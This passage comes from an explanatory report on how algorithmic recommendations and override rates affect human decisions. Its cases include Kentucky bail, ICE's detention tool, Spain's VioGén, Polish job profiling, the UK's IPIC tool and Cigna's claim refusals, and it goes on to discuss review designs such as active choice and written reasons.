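Agencies rarely randomise recommendations about whether to detain someone, so researchers rely on natural experiments, in which a new law or software update changes the recommendation for some cases but not others. Researchers can isolate the recommendation's effect if nothing else changed for those cases at the same time. Kentucky's 2011 bail law nearly meets that condition. A 2017 change to the software used in US immigration detention falls further short, but it shows what can happen when an agency removes one of the options its software can recommend.

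### Kentucky's new recommendation

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, describes the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. Before 8 June 2011, the officer could mention the defendant's risk level but didn't have to. From that date, the officer had to give the level, along with the new recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

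The legislature's recommendation of no money bail covered about 90 percent of cases, but judges had been setting no money bail in only 32 percent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend it for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The scores only rank defendants by risk, so the cut-off was a policy choice.

Albright studied more than 130,000 first bail decisions made from March 2011 to June 2013, while the scoring stayed the same. She calls a decision without money bail "lenient". The 2011 law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Because this would have changed the mix of people who reached a judge, she left those offences out.

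### Comparing two groups before and after

Lenient decisions might have become more common that summer even without the recommendation, perhaps because the jails were full. Albright's first method, difference-in-differences, accounts for this by using high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as a comparison group. In a made-up example, the share of lenient decisions rises from 30 to 47 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants and from 12 to 14 percent for high-risk ones. The two-point rise among high-risk defendants presumably reflects whatever affected everyone, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 17 − 2 = 15 percentage points.

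That subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Albright found no sign that they were already diverging, but she had less than three months of data from before the law.

Her actual estimate was also about 15 percentage points. Judges had been lenient in 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases, so lenient decisions became about 50 percent more common. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 points from a base of 60 percent at a score of 0, and 10.1 points from a base of 18 percent at a score of 13.

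Albright treats the 50 percent as an upper bound because the law introduced the recommendation and required judges to consider the risk level on the same day. Some judges may not have been hearing the risk level before then. If those judges became more lenient on learning that a defendant was "low risk", they were responding to the prediction rather than the recommendation.

### Comparing scores of 13 and 14

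A defendant who scores 13 is hardly less risky than one who scores 14, but after June 2011 only the lower score led to a recommendation against money bail. Albright's other method, difference-in-discontinuities, measures the jump in leniency between these two scores and compares it with the jump before the law.

| Period | Extra lenient decisions just below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| After the recommendation | 12.7 points |
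| Before the recommendation | 6.5 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

Two other differences at this cut-off explain part of the jump. The label changes from "high" to "moderate", and defendants just above the cut-off are more likely to have a previous felony conviction (about 60 percent, compared with 40 percent just below). Both differences existed before June 2011, so subtracting the earlier jump removes their effect. Judges were lenient in 16 percent of cases with a score of 14, so the remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40 percent.

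This estimate has the same weakness as the earlier one, because judges who started hearing the risk levels only in June 2011 would have begun responding to the labels then. To correct for this, Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels. She looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond to the label equally whenever they hear it, they had been using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

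The 6.2 points therefore include up to a fifth of the label's effect at the higher cut-off. If *R* is the effect of the recommendation and *L* is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points, then

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*.

Albright can't measure *L* directly, but she can put an upper limit on it. The 6.5-point jump before the law consisted of 80 percent of *L* plus the effect of the felony convictions. If convictions never make judges more lenient, *L* is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1. That puts *R* between 4.6 and 6.2 points, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off.

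The correction assumes that judges had used the levels equally often at both boundaries, and that those who hadn't used them would respond like those who had. The range also leaves out sampling error, which is considerable for the months before the law. The exact figures could easily be off by a few points, but the range suggests that most of the effect remains after the correction.

Albright therefore ran a simpler check on people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a risk score of 0, meaning no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges hardly need a label to see that such defendants are low risk, yet lenient decisions for this group rose about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. The group makes up only 7 percent of cases, but it is hard to see how new information about risk could explain the increase.

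### Beliefs or blame

In Albright's model, a recommendation that only gives judges information about a defendant's risk should change nothing for judges who already know that risk. If it also protects them from blame, they should become more lenient, because a recommendation against money bail lets a judge share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. In the threshold model that explained why reviewers leave recommendations in place, sharing the blame would raise the level of risk a judge accepts before requiring money.

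Albright concludes that recommendations can change a judge's liability as well as the judge's beliefs, because decisions changed even where judges learned little or nothing about risk. She also cites anecdotes of New York City judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics in Milwaukee pointed out that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

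The study is stronger evidence against the first explanation than for the second, since Albright had no measure of how much blame judges expected. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because an elected legislature had made it, or because they thought it showed what other judges would now do. The need to give a reason could also have discouraged overrides, though probably not by much if a two-word reason was enough. Comparing judges about to face voters with those who had years left in office could test the blame explanation. If blame matters, the recommendation should have changed more decisions among judges close to an election.

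### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain people it is trying to deport or let them live at home in the meantime. Since 2012, its officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public and recommends what to do. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release.

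The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said it made the change to fit a presidential order on border security and immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of releasing people while their cases continued. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

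Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions about people ICE arrested just before and just after that date. The two groups were presumably similar, so a sudden drop in releases would suggest that the software change caused it. The share of people ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent.

Officers could still release people by overriding the tool. They did so only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, which cancelled some of the extra overrides.

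According to Hausman, ICE officers overrode "release" recommendations well over half the time before the risk tool stopped making them, but almost never overrode "detain" recommendations. He knows of no other setting in which people so rarely reject a risk tool's advice to detain, and suggests the reason may be that the officers, who answer to supervisors, lack the independence of judges.

Albright points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so the fall in releases can't be attributed to the recommendations alone. An officer might have detained someone because the tool now showed a higher flight risk. Hausman likewise says he can't measure how much each change contributed. The Kentucky study is better evidence of the recommendations' effect, because the risk scores there stayed the same.

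### Low-risk people in New York

*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) analyses figures from ICE's New York office that raise a further question about how the change worked. The analysis was done for a lawsuit in which the New York Civil Liberties Union represented the plaintiffs. The table covers only people whom the tool rated as low risk on both counts, and it leaves out 2017, when the change took place.

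| Year | People | Tool: release | Tool: detain | Tool: ask a supervisor | Released or offered bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 96 | 1 | 215 | 116 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 44 | 1 | 30 | 94 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 31 | 0 | 47 | 66 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 19 | 144 | 5 | 158 |

In 2018, the tool recommended detention for 19 of these 163 people and referred the other 144 to a supervisor without recommending detention. ICE detained 158 of the 163, including at least 139 of those referred, and deference to a "detain" recommendation can't explain those 139 decisions.

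The removal of the "release" recommendation might explain the New York figures in the way Albright's account suggests, because an official who released someone could no longer defend the decision by citing the tool's recommendation. But supervisors may have been carrying out the new detention policy, and might have detained the same people whatever the software recommended. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

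They also show that practice can change sharply without a new recommendation. Between 2014 and 2015, the share of these low-risk people whom ICE detained rose from 35 to 76 percent, while the share whom the tool recommended releasing fell only from 71 to 64 percent. The tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, but it had never recommended bond for this group. Comparing all the years before June 2017 with all the years after would therefore mix the software change with earlier shifts in practice. Hausman's later study avoids most of this problem by focusing on the date of the change.

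The 2017 change was part of a longer pattern. *Punishing With Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) argued that political preferences drove its recommendations more than risk did. Agencies are entitled to change policy, but Hausman is concerned that outsiders can't easily see a change made inside the software. Officers remained the official decision-makers both before and after the agency changed what the tool could recommend.

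### Judges who kept setting money bail

Other research on Kentucky seems at first to contradict Albright's results. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below where it started.

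Much of the gap between four points and Albright's 15 comes from what each study counted. Albright counted decisions not to require money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted people who got out of jail, including those who paid. If a judge no longer requires $200 bail from a defendant who would have paid it the same day, that adds a lenient decision but not a release. Judges were lenient in only about a third of cases when 63 percent of these defendants were already getting out, so many must have been paying. The recommendation seems to have spared more people from having to pay than from staying in jail.

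Studies that use the same measure get similar results. The Intercept (2020) reports that an earlier study by Megan Stevenson found that releases without payment rose 13 points in the months after the law. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the publication. Albright's data stop in mid-2013, so they don't cover most of this decline. Kentucky also switched to a different risk tool in July 2013, which makes it hard to tell whether judges grew tired of the recommendation or responded to the new tool.

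Judges also varied widely. Some released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge released 37 percent of them this way, going against the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Stevenson and Doleac found even less change in Virginia, where a tool adopted in 2002 recommended keeping low-risk offenders out of prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted from custody fell from 34 to 33 percent. Jail populations fell steeply in New Jersey after a reform that included risk assessment, but that reform changed much else about bail. Stevenson and Doleac note that New Jersey's governors, who appoint its judges, supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges face elections in which voters may punish leniency. A recommendation can shield judges from some of the political risk of leniency,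 but apparently not enough to reassure all of them.

### Many changed decisions and many overrides

A recommendation can change many decisions even when judges override it most of the time. If the recommendation made no judge harsher, Albright's upper-bound estimate implies that 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky divide roughly as follows.

| What the judge did | Defendants |
|---|---|
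| Would have required no money anyway | 31 |
| Required no money because of the recommendation | 15 |
| Required money despite the recommendation | 54 |

Judges override the recommendation for 54 of the 100, yet it also changes the outcome for 15. The override rate depends on how far the recommendation is from what judges already do, while the number of outcomes it changes depends on how many decisions are close enough for a recommendation to sway. If the legislature had recommended leniency only for the lowest scores, judges would have overridden the recommendation less often, but there would also have been fewer decisions for it to change.

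ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, but they would have detained most of these people anyway. The 2017 software change reduced releases by about five in every 100 cases. This was a smaller change than in Kentucky, at least in percentage points, even though ICE's override rate was much lower.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool gave judges a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. But release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation switched from "release" to "detain". The displayed score also changed there, from 5 to 6,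 so the recommendation may not account for the whole drop.

### Were the overrides any good?

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise, the comparison would be unfair to a judge who deliberately releases more people than the algorithm's designers would, since more releases usually mean more missed court dates and new arrests. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked whether those 80 had more missed court dates and new arrests than the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have had.

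The judge may have jailed some of those 80 lowest-scoring people, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if free. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could see how low-scoring defendants behave when almost all of them are free. They extended the pattern across judges to estimate, for different score cutoffs, what would happen if every defendant below the cutoff went free.

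By this measure, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. On average, the overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, without reducing the number jailed.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an override rate alone wouldn't have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to start detaining low-risk people after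 a defendant from one of their earlier cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

These results come from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They depend on the estimates for people whom judges jailed and on judges having a single goal. The law in this city requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and the results were similar when the researchers analyzed each kind of misconduct separately. But the analysis would treat a judge's decision to release a single parent for the sake of the children as a poor prediction.

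If the results are right, weakening the recommendation could easily make decisions worse. Judges would probably override it more often, and most of them override it badly. The effect isn't certain, because the study measured only the overrides judges already make, and the extra ones would be in cases where they now follow the algorithm. Fear of blame may be suppressing some well-founded disagreements in those cases, but it may equally be suppressing weak hunches.

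The effect of a weaker recommendation also depends on what the system recommends. In Kentucky, it would presumably have meant that more defendants had to pay for their release. At ICE, it might have meant that fewer low-risk people were detained, although in 2018 the New York office detained nearly all the low-risk people whose cases the tool left to a supervisor.

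## Override rates and case reports from systems in use

Researchers could assess the quality of bail judges' overrides because they knew how many of the released defendants had avoided misconduct. Most organisations know only how often their reviewers override. A low rate could mean that the tool is accurate, as managers may claim, or that nobody checks its recommendations, as critics claim, and the rate alone can't show which is true.

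### One rate, several explanations

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. Then

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose three offices each have an override rate of 3 percent. Each case has two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it. The table shows how each office could arrive at that rate in every 1,000 cases.

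| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations changed | Overrides | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 170 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Office A's tool is wrong 3 percent of the time, and its reviewers catch every error. Office B's tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, and its reviewers catch 15 percent of the errors. In office C, the reviewers correct 10 errors and introduce 20, so the office would make 10 fewer errors without their review.

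Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 6 to 3 percent after a software update, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations.

The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected, because each correction requires an override. If a manager learns from another source that the tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, an override rate of 3 percent means reviewers corrected at most 30 percent of the errors. A rate close to zero means nearly every recommendation became the outcome, whether right or wrong.

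### Planted errors and blind second reviews

An office can measure *h* by planting errors. It takes old cases whose correct outcome it has established, attaches wrong recommendations to them and mixes them into the queue. It also has to stop decisions on these cases from taking effect, so that no claimant receives a false refusal.

Reviewers in office A would catch all the planted errors, and those in office B would catch about 15 percent. If office B plants 200 errors and its reviewers catch 30, the margin of error on the catch rate, *h*, is about plus or minus five percentage points. Assuming that reviewers never change a correct recommendation, the system's error rate, *e*, is the override rate divided by *h*. For office B, that is 3 percent divided by 15 percent, or 20 percent. Given the margin of error on *h*, *e* could be anywhere from 15 to 30 percent.

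The office can test that assumption by also planting cases with correct recommendations, which measures *f*. Rearranging the equation then gives

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

If reviewers wrongly change just 1 percent of correct recommendations, the estimate of *e* falls from 20 percent to about 14 percent. Correct recommendations are so numerous that these mistakes would make up more than a quarter of all overrides.

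Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, participants caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. An office that planted only typing errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers who suspect a test may also look harder than usual.

Blind second reviews let an office measure how often reviewers catch the tool's real errors, without inventing any. The office gives a random sample of finished cases to other reviewers, who see neither the recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. If these reviewers were always right, they would disagree with the tool in 3 percent of office A's cases and 20 percent of office B's. Each office could then count how many of the tool's errors the first reviewers had caught.

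Second reviewers also make mistakes. If they were wrong in 5 percent of cases, independently of the tool, they would disagree with office A's tool in nearly 8 percent of cases, and its error rate would appear more than twice as high as it is. A third person therefore needs to settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the tool. The sample must also include accepted recommendations, because an office that rechecks only its overrides will find correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly changed but none of the errors they accepted.

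Worledge and colleagues used a similar method in their audit of default judgments. Court staff had caught none of the six serious errors in the random sample, but six cases are too few to tell how often staff usually catch such errors.

### Spain's 95 percent

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk of further violence against women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the violence and the people involved, and the system adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. The level is a prediction, but it also works as a recommendation because each level brings a set of protective measures, from occasional phone calls at "low" to permanent protection at "extreme".

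At the end of the form, the screen shows a summary of the answers and a question about whether the officer agrees with the automatic result, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the system's developers. An officer who disagrees has to choose another risk level and give reasons. The developers say officers agree with the result about 95 percent of the time, citing a 2014 study by Zurita.

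*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, takes the figure from the same study, but one passage gives it as 95 percent of officers instead of 95 percent of cases. These claims differ because agreement in 95 percent of cases could mean that every officer overrides now and then, or that a few do so often and the rest never do. In 2024, officials again gave a figure of about 95 percent, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries findings by the New York Times. They may have made a new count or repeated the old one. The police had replaced the forms at least twice since 2014.

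Taken at face value, the figure means officers overrode VioGén about 5 percent of the time. If VioGén gave 10 percent of women the wrong level, overrides corrected at most half of those errors.

Officers can also influence the result before the system calculates it, because they choose the answers on the form. Under *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) from Spain's Interior Ministry, they complete the initial form as many times as necessary before sending their final report to the court. An officer who finds the level too low could therefore change it by reconsidering a doubtful answer instead of registering disagreement at the end, and the override rate would not include that change.

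An override can also make a decision worse, and a count of overrides would still include it as an example of human judgement. In September 2020, Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection that the Civil Guard, a national police force, had given a woman who reported her husband. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm had rated her risk as "low", and officers lowered it to "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, without further inquiries.

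Eticas reported two years later that officers could only raise the level. The rule may have changed after the events in the court case, or Eticas may have been mistaken, since the ministry gave it no access to the system's data. Whether officers can lower the level affects how to interpret the 5 percent, because if they can't, their overrides can't correct cases where the system overestimated the danger.

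The New York Times also examined what happened to women after their assessments. By the ministry's count, about 8 percent of those at the lowest level and 14 percent of those at "low" reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had one of the two lowest ratings.

Those 55 are 56 percent of the women in the review. According to official statistics that Eticas reproduces, the same two levels covered between 87 and 94 percent of active cases from 2015 to 2021. Women at these levels therefore seem to have been less likely to be killed than women at higher levels, even though the police gave the latter more protection. The comparison is rough because the killings and the case counts may cover different years. It suggests that the ratings contain information about danger,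 but not enough to make it safe to accept a low rating without checking it carefully.

None of these figures is the error rate used in the equation. A rating of "low" isn't necessarily wrong when violence follows, just as a forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain isn't necessarily wrong when it rains. Testing whether the automatic result kept officers from giving higher ratings would require experienced officers to rate the same files without seeing it. If they had rated many of the 55 women higher, the default would plausibly be part of the explanation. If they had also rated them low, the problem would more likely lie in the information available to everyone.

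The ministry says officers make the final decision, using their knowledge and experience to agree or disagree with the system. It introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). New rules that took effect on 30 June 2025 abolished the "not appreciated" level, partly because some women with that rating were later assaulted. An officer can therefore no longer lower a case from "low" to "not appreciated", as happened in the court case.

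### One override in a hundred in Poland

Polish job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014 to 2019, they used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The system gave between 0 and 8 points for each piece of information, some of it collected in a computer-based interview with a clerk, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that a question about the main obstacle to finding work allowed only 22 preset answers. It also reports that 2 percent of people were placed in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

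Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result. Early statistics showed that they changed it in just under one case in 100, according to *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. The main reason was that they had too little time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

That explanation makes it less likely that the low rate reflected an accurate tool, but it doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. Given the ceiling on the rate, if 5 percent of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected no more than a fifth of them. These were early figures, and clerks may have behaved differently once they knew the system better.

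The labour ministry intended the system to be advisory and left the final choice to staff. But it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, and frequent overrides of the computer's result would have made them less uniform. Staff could reasonably have concluded that the ministry hoped they would seldom use their power to override.

A clerk's failure to intervene could have lasting consequences. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Someone in the wrong profile therefore depended heavily on the clerk to notice the mistake. Because many people could not appeal, a low number of appeals would not have shown that the profiles were accurate.

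### A reason for every rejection in the UK

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends what immigration staff should do next, including in cases about deportation and immigration bail conditions. The dispute over IPIC concerns the design of the screen more than an override rate. Privacy International, which has seen training materials for the tool, says that staff have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one.

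Requiring caseworkers to explain rejections but not acceptances would affect any override rate calculated from the system's records. Suppose caseworkers consider 50 of 1,000 recommendations unsuitable but reject only 30, because the other 20 don't seem worth an explanation. The records would show an override rate of 3 percent and count the other 20 as agreement. An auditor could read the reasons for the 30 rejections but would find none for the 970 acceptances, which include any errors that caseworkers let through.

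An override rate would also leave out cases that never reach a caseworker. The Home Office told the ICO that its rules search a wide pool of records, that managers can narrow the results and that staff receive the cases in order of priority. If the rules wrongly leave out a person whose case needs attention, caseworkers have no recommendation to reject and would miss the case however well they reviewed the others.

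The Home Office says that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, is not trained on data and does no profiling. Spain's Interior Ministry also stresses that VioGén doesn't learn from its results. These points have little bearing on how closely staff examine a recommendation, because a fixed rule can produce a default as easily as a trained model. They may still reassure people who worry about unpredictable software.

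Privacy International filed its complaint about IPIC on 18 August 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page submission also covers a second tool, used in reviews of electronic monitoring, and objects to "design nudges" towards acceptance. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) lists Home Office manuals and a training guide among its supporting documents. These are good evidence of what the screen requires, but staff may not always follow the manuals. Figures on how many recommendations staff reject, and how many they should have rejected, would show how much the extra explanation matters.

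### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs off on such refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took 10 seconds.

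According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Some reviews may have taken longer, but if properly reviewing a file takes even one minute, doctors could have done so for at most 2 percent of these claims.

Usage data can prove that a reviewer did not look at the evidence when the time recorded is shorter than anyone needs to open a file. Among reviewers who do look at the evidence, time is a poor guide to quality, as in the emissions experiment.

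The review time doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims that the company had a right to refuse. If the list was accurate, most of the quick refusals were correct under Cigna's rules. With so little checking, though, almost any mistake in the list would have led to a wrong refusal.

The override rate in Cigna's batch process for reviewing claims is unknown. The spreadsheet that reporters saw counted each doctor's refusals, and the reporters couldn't establish how many of the system's claims Cigna paid. To overrule a refusal, a doctor would have had to leave the batch process and look at the individual claim, while a monthly scorecard tracked how many cases each doctor handled. Former executives said the ordinary process, in which a nurse screens a claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few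 hundred dollars per refusal.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. Cigna officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had needed an ordinary review costing a few hundred dollars, the reviews would have cost more than the refusals saved. Cigna added the test, which changed the default from paying to refusing for diagnoses that weren't on the list. According to former employees, still nobody read the file.

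Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000. The success rate of the appeals couldn't establish how many of the other refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson said the company "categorically" disagreed with the description. These replies don't explain the 1.2-second figure, and Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

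The Associated Press (2023) reported that patients then filed a class action in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had not examined claims individually as California law requires. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the figures of 300,000 refusals and 1.2 seconds but cites ProPublica's article for them, so it does not independently confirm the numbers.

### Why failures dominate case reports

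ProPublica's article opens with the case of Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the blood test that confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

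The claimant was unusual because he is a physician and kept going after losing his first appeal, which few people would do over $350. Reporters and courts mostly hear from people like him, who believe a system has wronged them and have the time and knowledge to object. They are unlikely to hear from someone who received the correct outcome from a reviewer who never looked at the case, because that person has no reason to complain.

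Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. If one in 20 people who receive a wrong decision complains, and one in 1,000 who receive a correct one does, the office gets about ten complaints of each kind. About half of the complaints are justified, so a reporter who saw only the complaints would greatly overestimate the error rate, which is 2 percent. But the office would undercount its errors if it relied on the justified complaints, because 190 people with wrong decisions never complained.

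Some failures are also more visible than others. People who receive payments in error rarely report them, and a woman whose risk VioGén overestimates gets police protection that she may welcome. Successful overrides are even harder to find. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and she comes to no harm, nobody can tell whether the extra protection prevented an attack or she would have been safe anyway.

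Reporters and campaigners also tend to investigate systems where they suspect a problem. An insurer whose doctors read every file before refusing a claim would be unlikely to attract an investigation. Four well-known systems can therefore show that careless review happens, and how, but not how common it is. If the former Cigna doctors described their work accurately, a doctor's signature on a refusal doesn't guarantee that a doctor read the file. Measuring how often the refusals were wrong would require a random sample of cases, including those nobody appealed.

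## Tests of review designs meant to weaken the default

An organisation that wants reviewers to do more than sign off on a model's recommendations can leave the decision field blank, ask for reasons, warn about errors, have reviewers judge each case before seeing the recommendation, send them fewer cases or show them better evidence. Researchers have tested all of these designs, but seldom on a screen where the model's recommendation was already selected.

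### Active choice

With an active choice, no outcome is preselected, so a hurried reviewer must select one. Accepting the recommendation takes as many clicks as rejecting it, but the reviewer can still follow it without thinking.

In *Effect of an Automated Patient Dashboard Using Active Choice and Peer Comparison*, Patel, Kurtzman and colleagues (2018) tested active choice with 96 primary-care physicians in Pennsylvania. A third of them worked as usual. The rest received an email linking to a list of their patients who met the guidelines for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but had no record of a prescription. For each patient, the physician chose a standard dose, another dose, another statin or no prescription. Half of the physicians with the list also learned how their prescribing rate compared with their colleagues'.

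| | Usual care | Active choice | Active choice and comparison with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Opened the list | – | 16 | 12 |
| Signed prescriptions from it | – | 2 | 8 |
| Patients prescribed a statin within two months | 2.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |

After adjustment, active choice alone raised prescribing by 4.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 13.1, so it may have made no difference. Active choice with the comparison raised it by 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5). That doesn't prove that the comparison helped, because the two groups with the list ended up only 1.3 points apart.

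Physicians in the active-choice group prescribed statins to about 70 more patients than they would have at the usual-care rate, but only two of them signed prescriptions from the list. Those two may account for most of the increase, which would help explain why the estimate is so uncertain.

The form also favored prescribing. One button selected the standard dose for every patient at once, and physicians had to give a reason only if they chose not to prescribe. But they could also ignore the email, and 36 of the 64 who received it never opened the list. Their patients generally stayed without a statin, so doing nothing still had a default outcome even though the form had no default option.

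Prompts during a patient's visit are harder to ignore. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviews two studies at three neighbouring practices where a prompt asked physicians to accept or cancel an order. Compared with practices without the prompt, order rates rose by 11.8 percentage points for colonoscopies, 12.4 for mammograms and 6.6 for flu vaccines. The studies weren't randomised, so other differences between the practices may have contributed.

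All of these studies compared active choice with no prompt. They show that physicians order more of a treatment when a system prompts them about it, but not whether reviewers would catch more wrong recommendations on an empty form than on a pre-ticked one.

### Written reasons for overrides

*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that discouraged unnecessary antibiotics by asking clinicians to write a reason, which took effort and which colleagues might read. The trial enrolled 269 clinicians at 49 clinics. When some of them ordered an antibiotic for a cold, flu or acute bronchitis, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason, which went into the patient's record. Clinicians could cancel the order without giving a reason, but if they kept the order and left the box empty, the record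 stated, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given."

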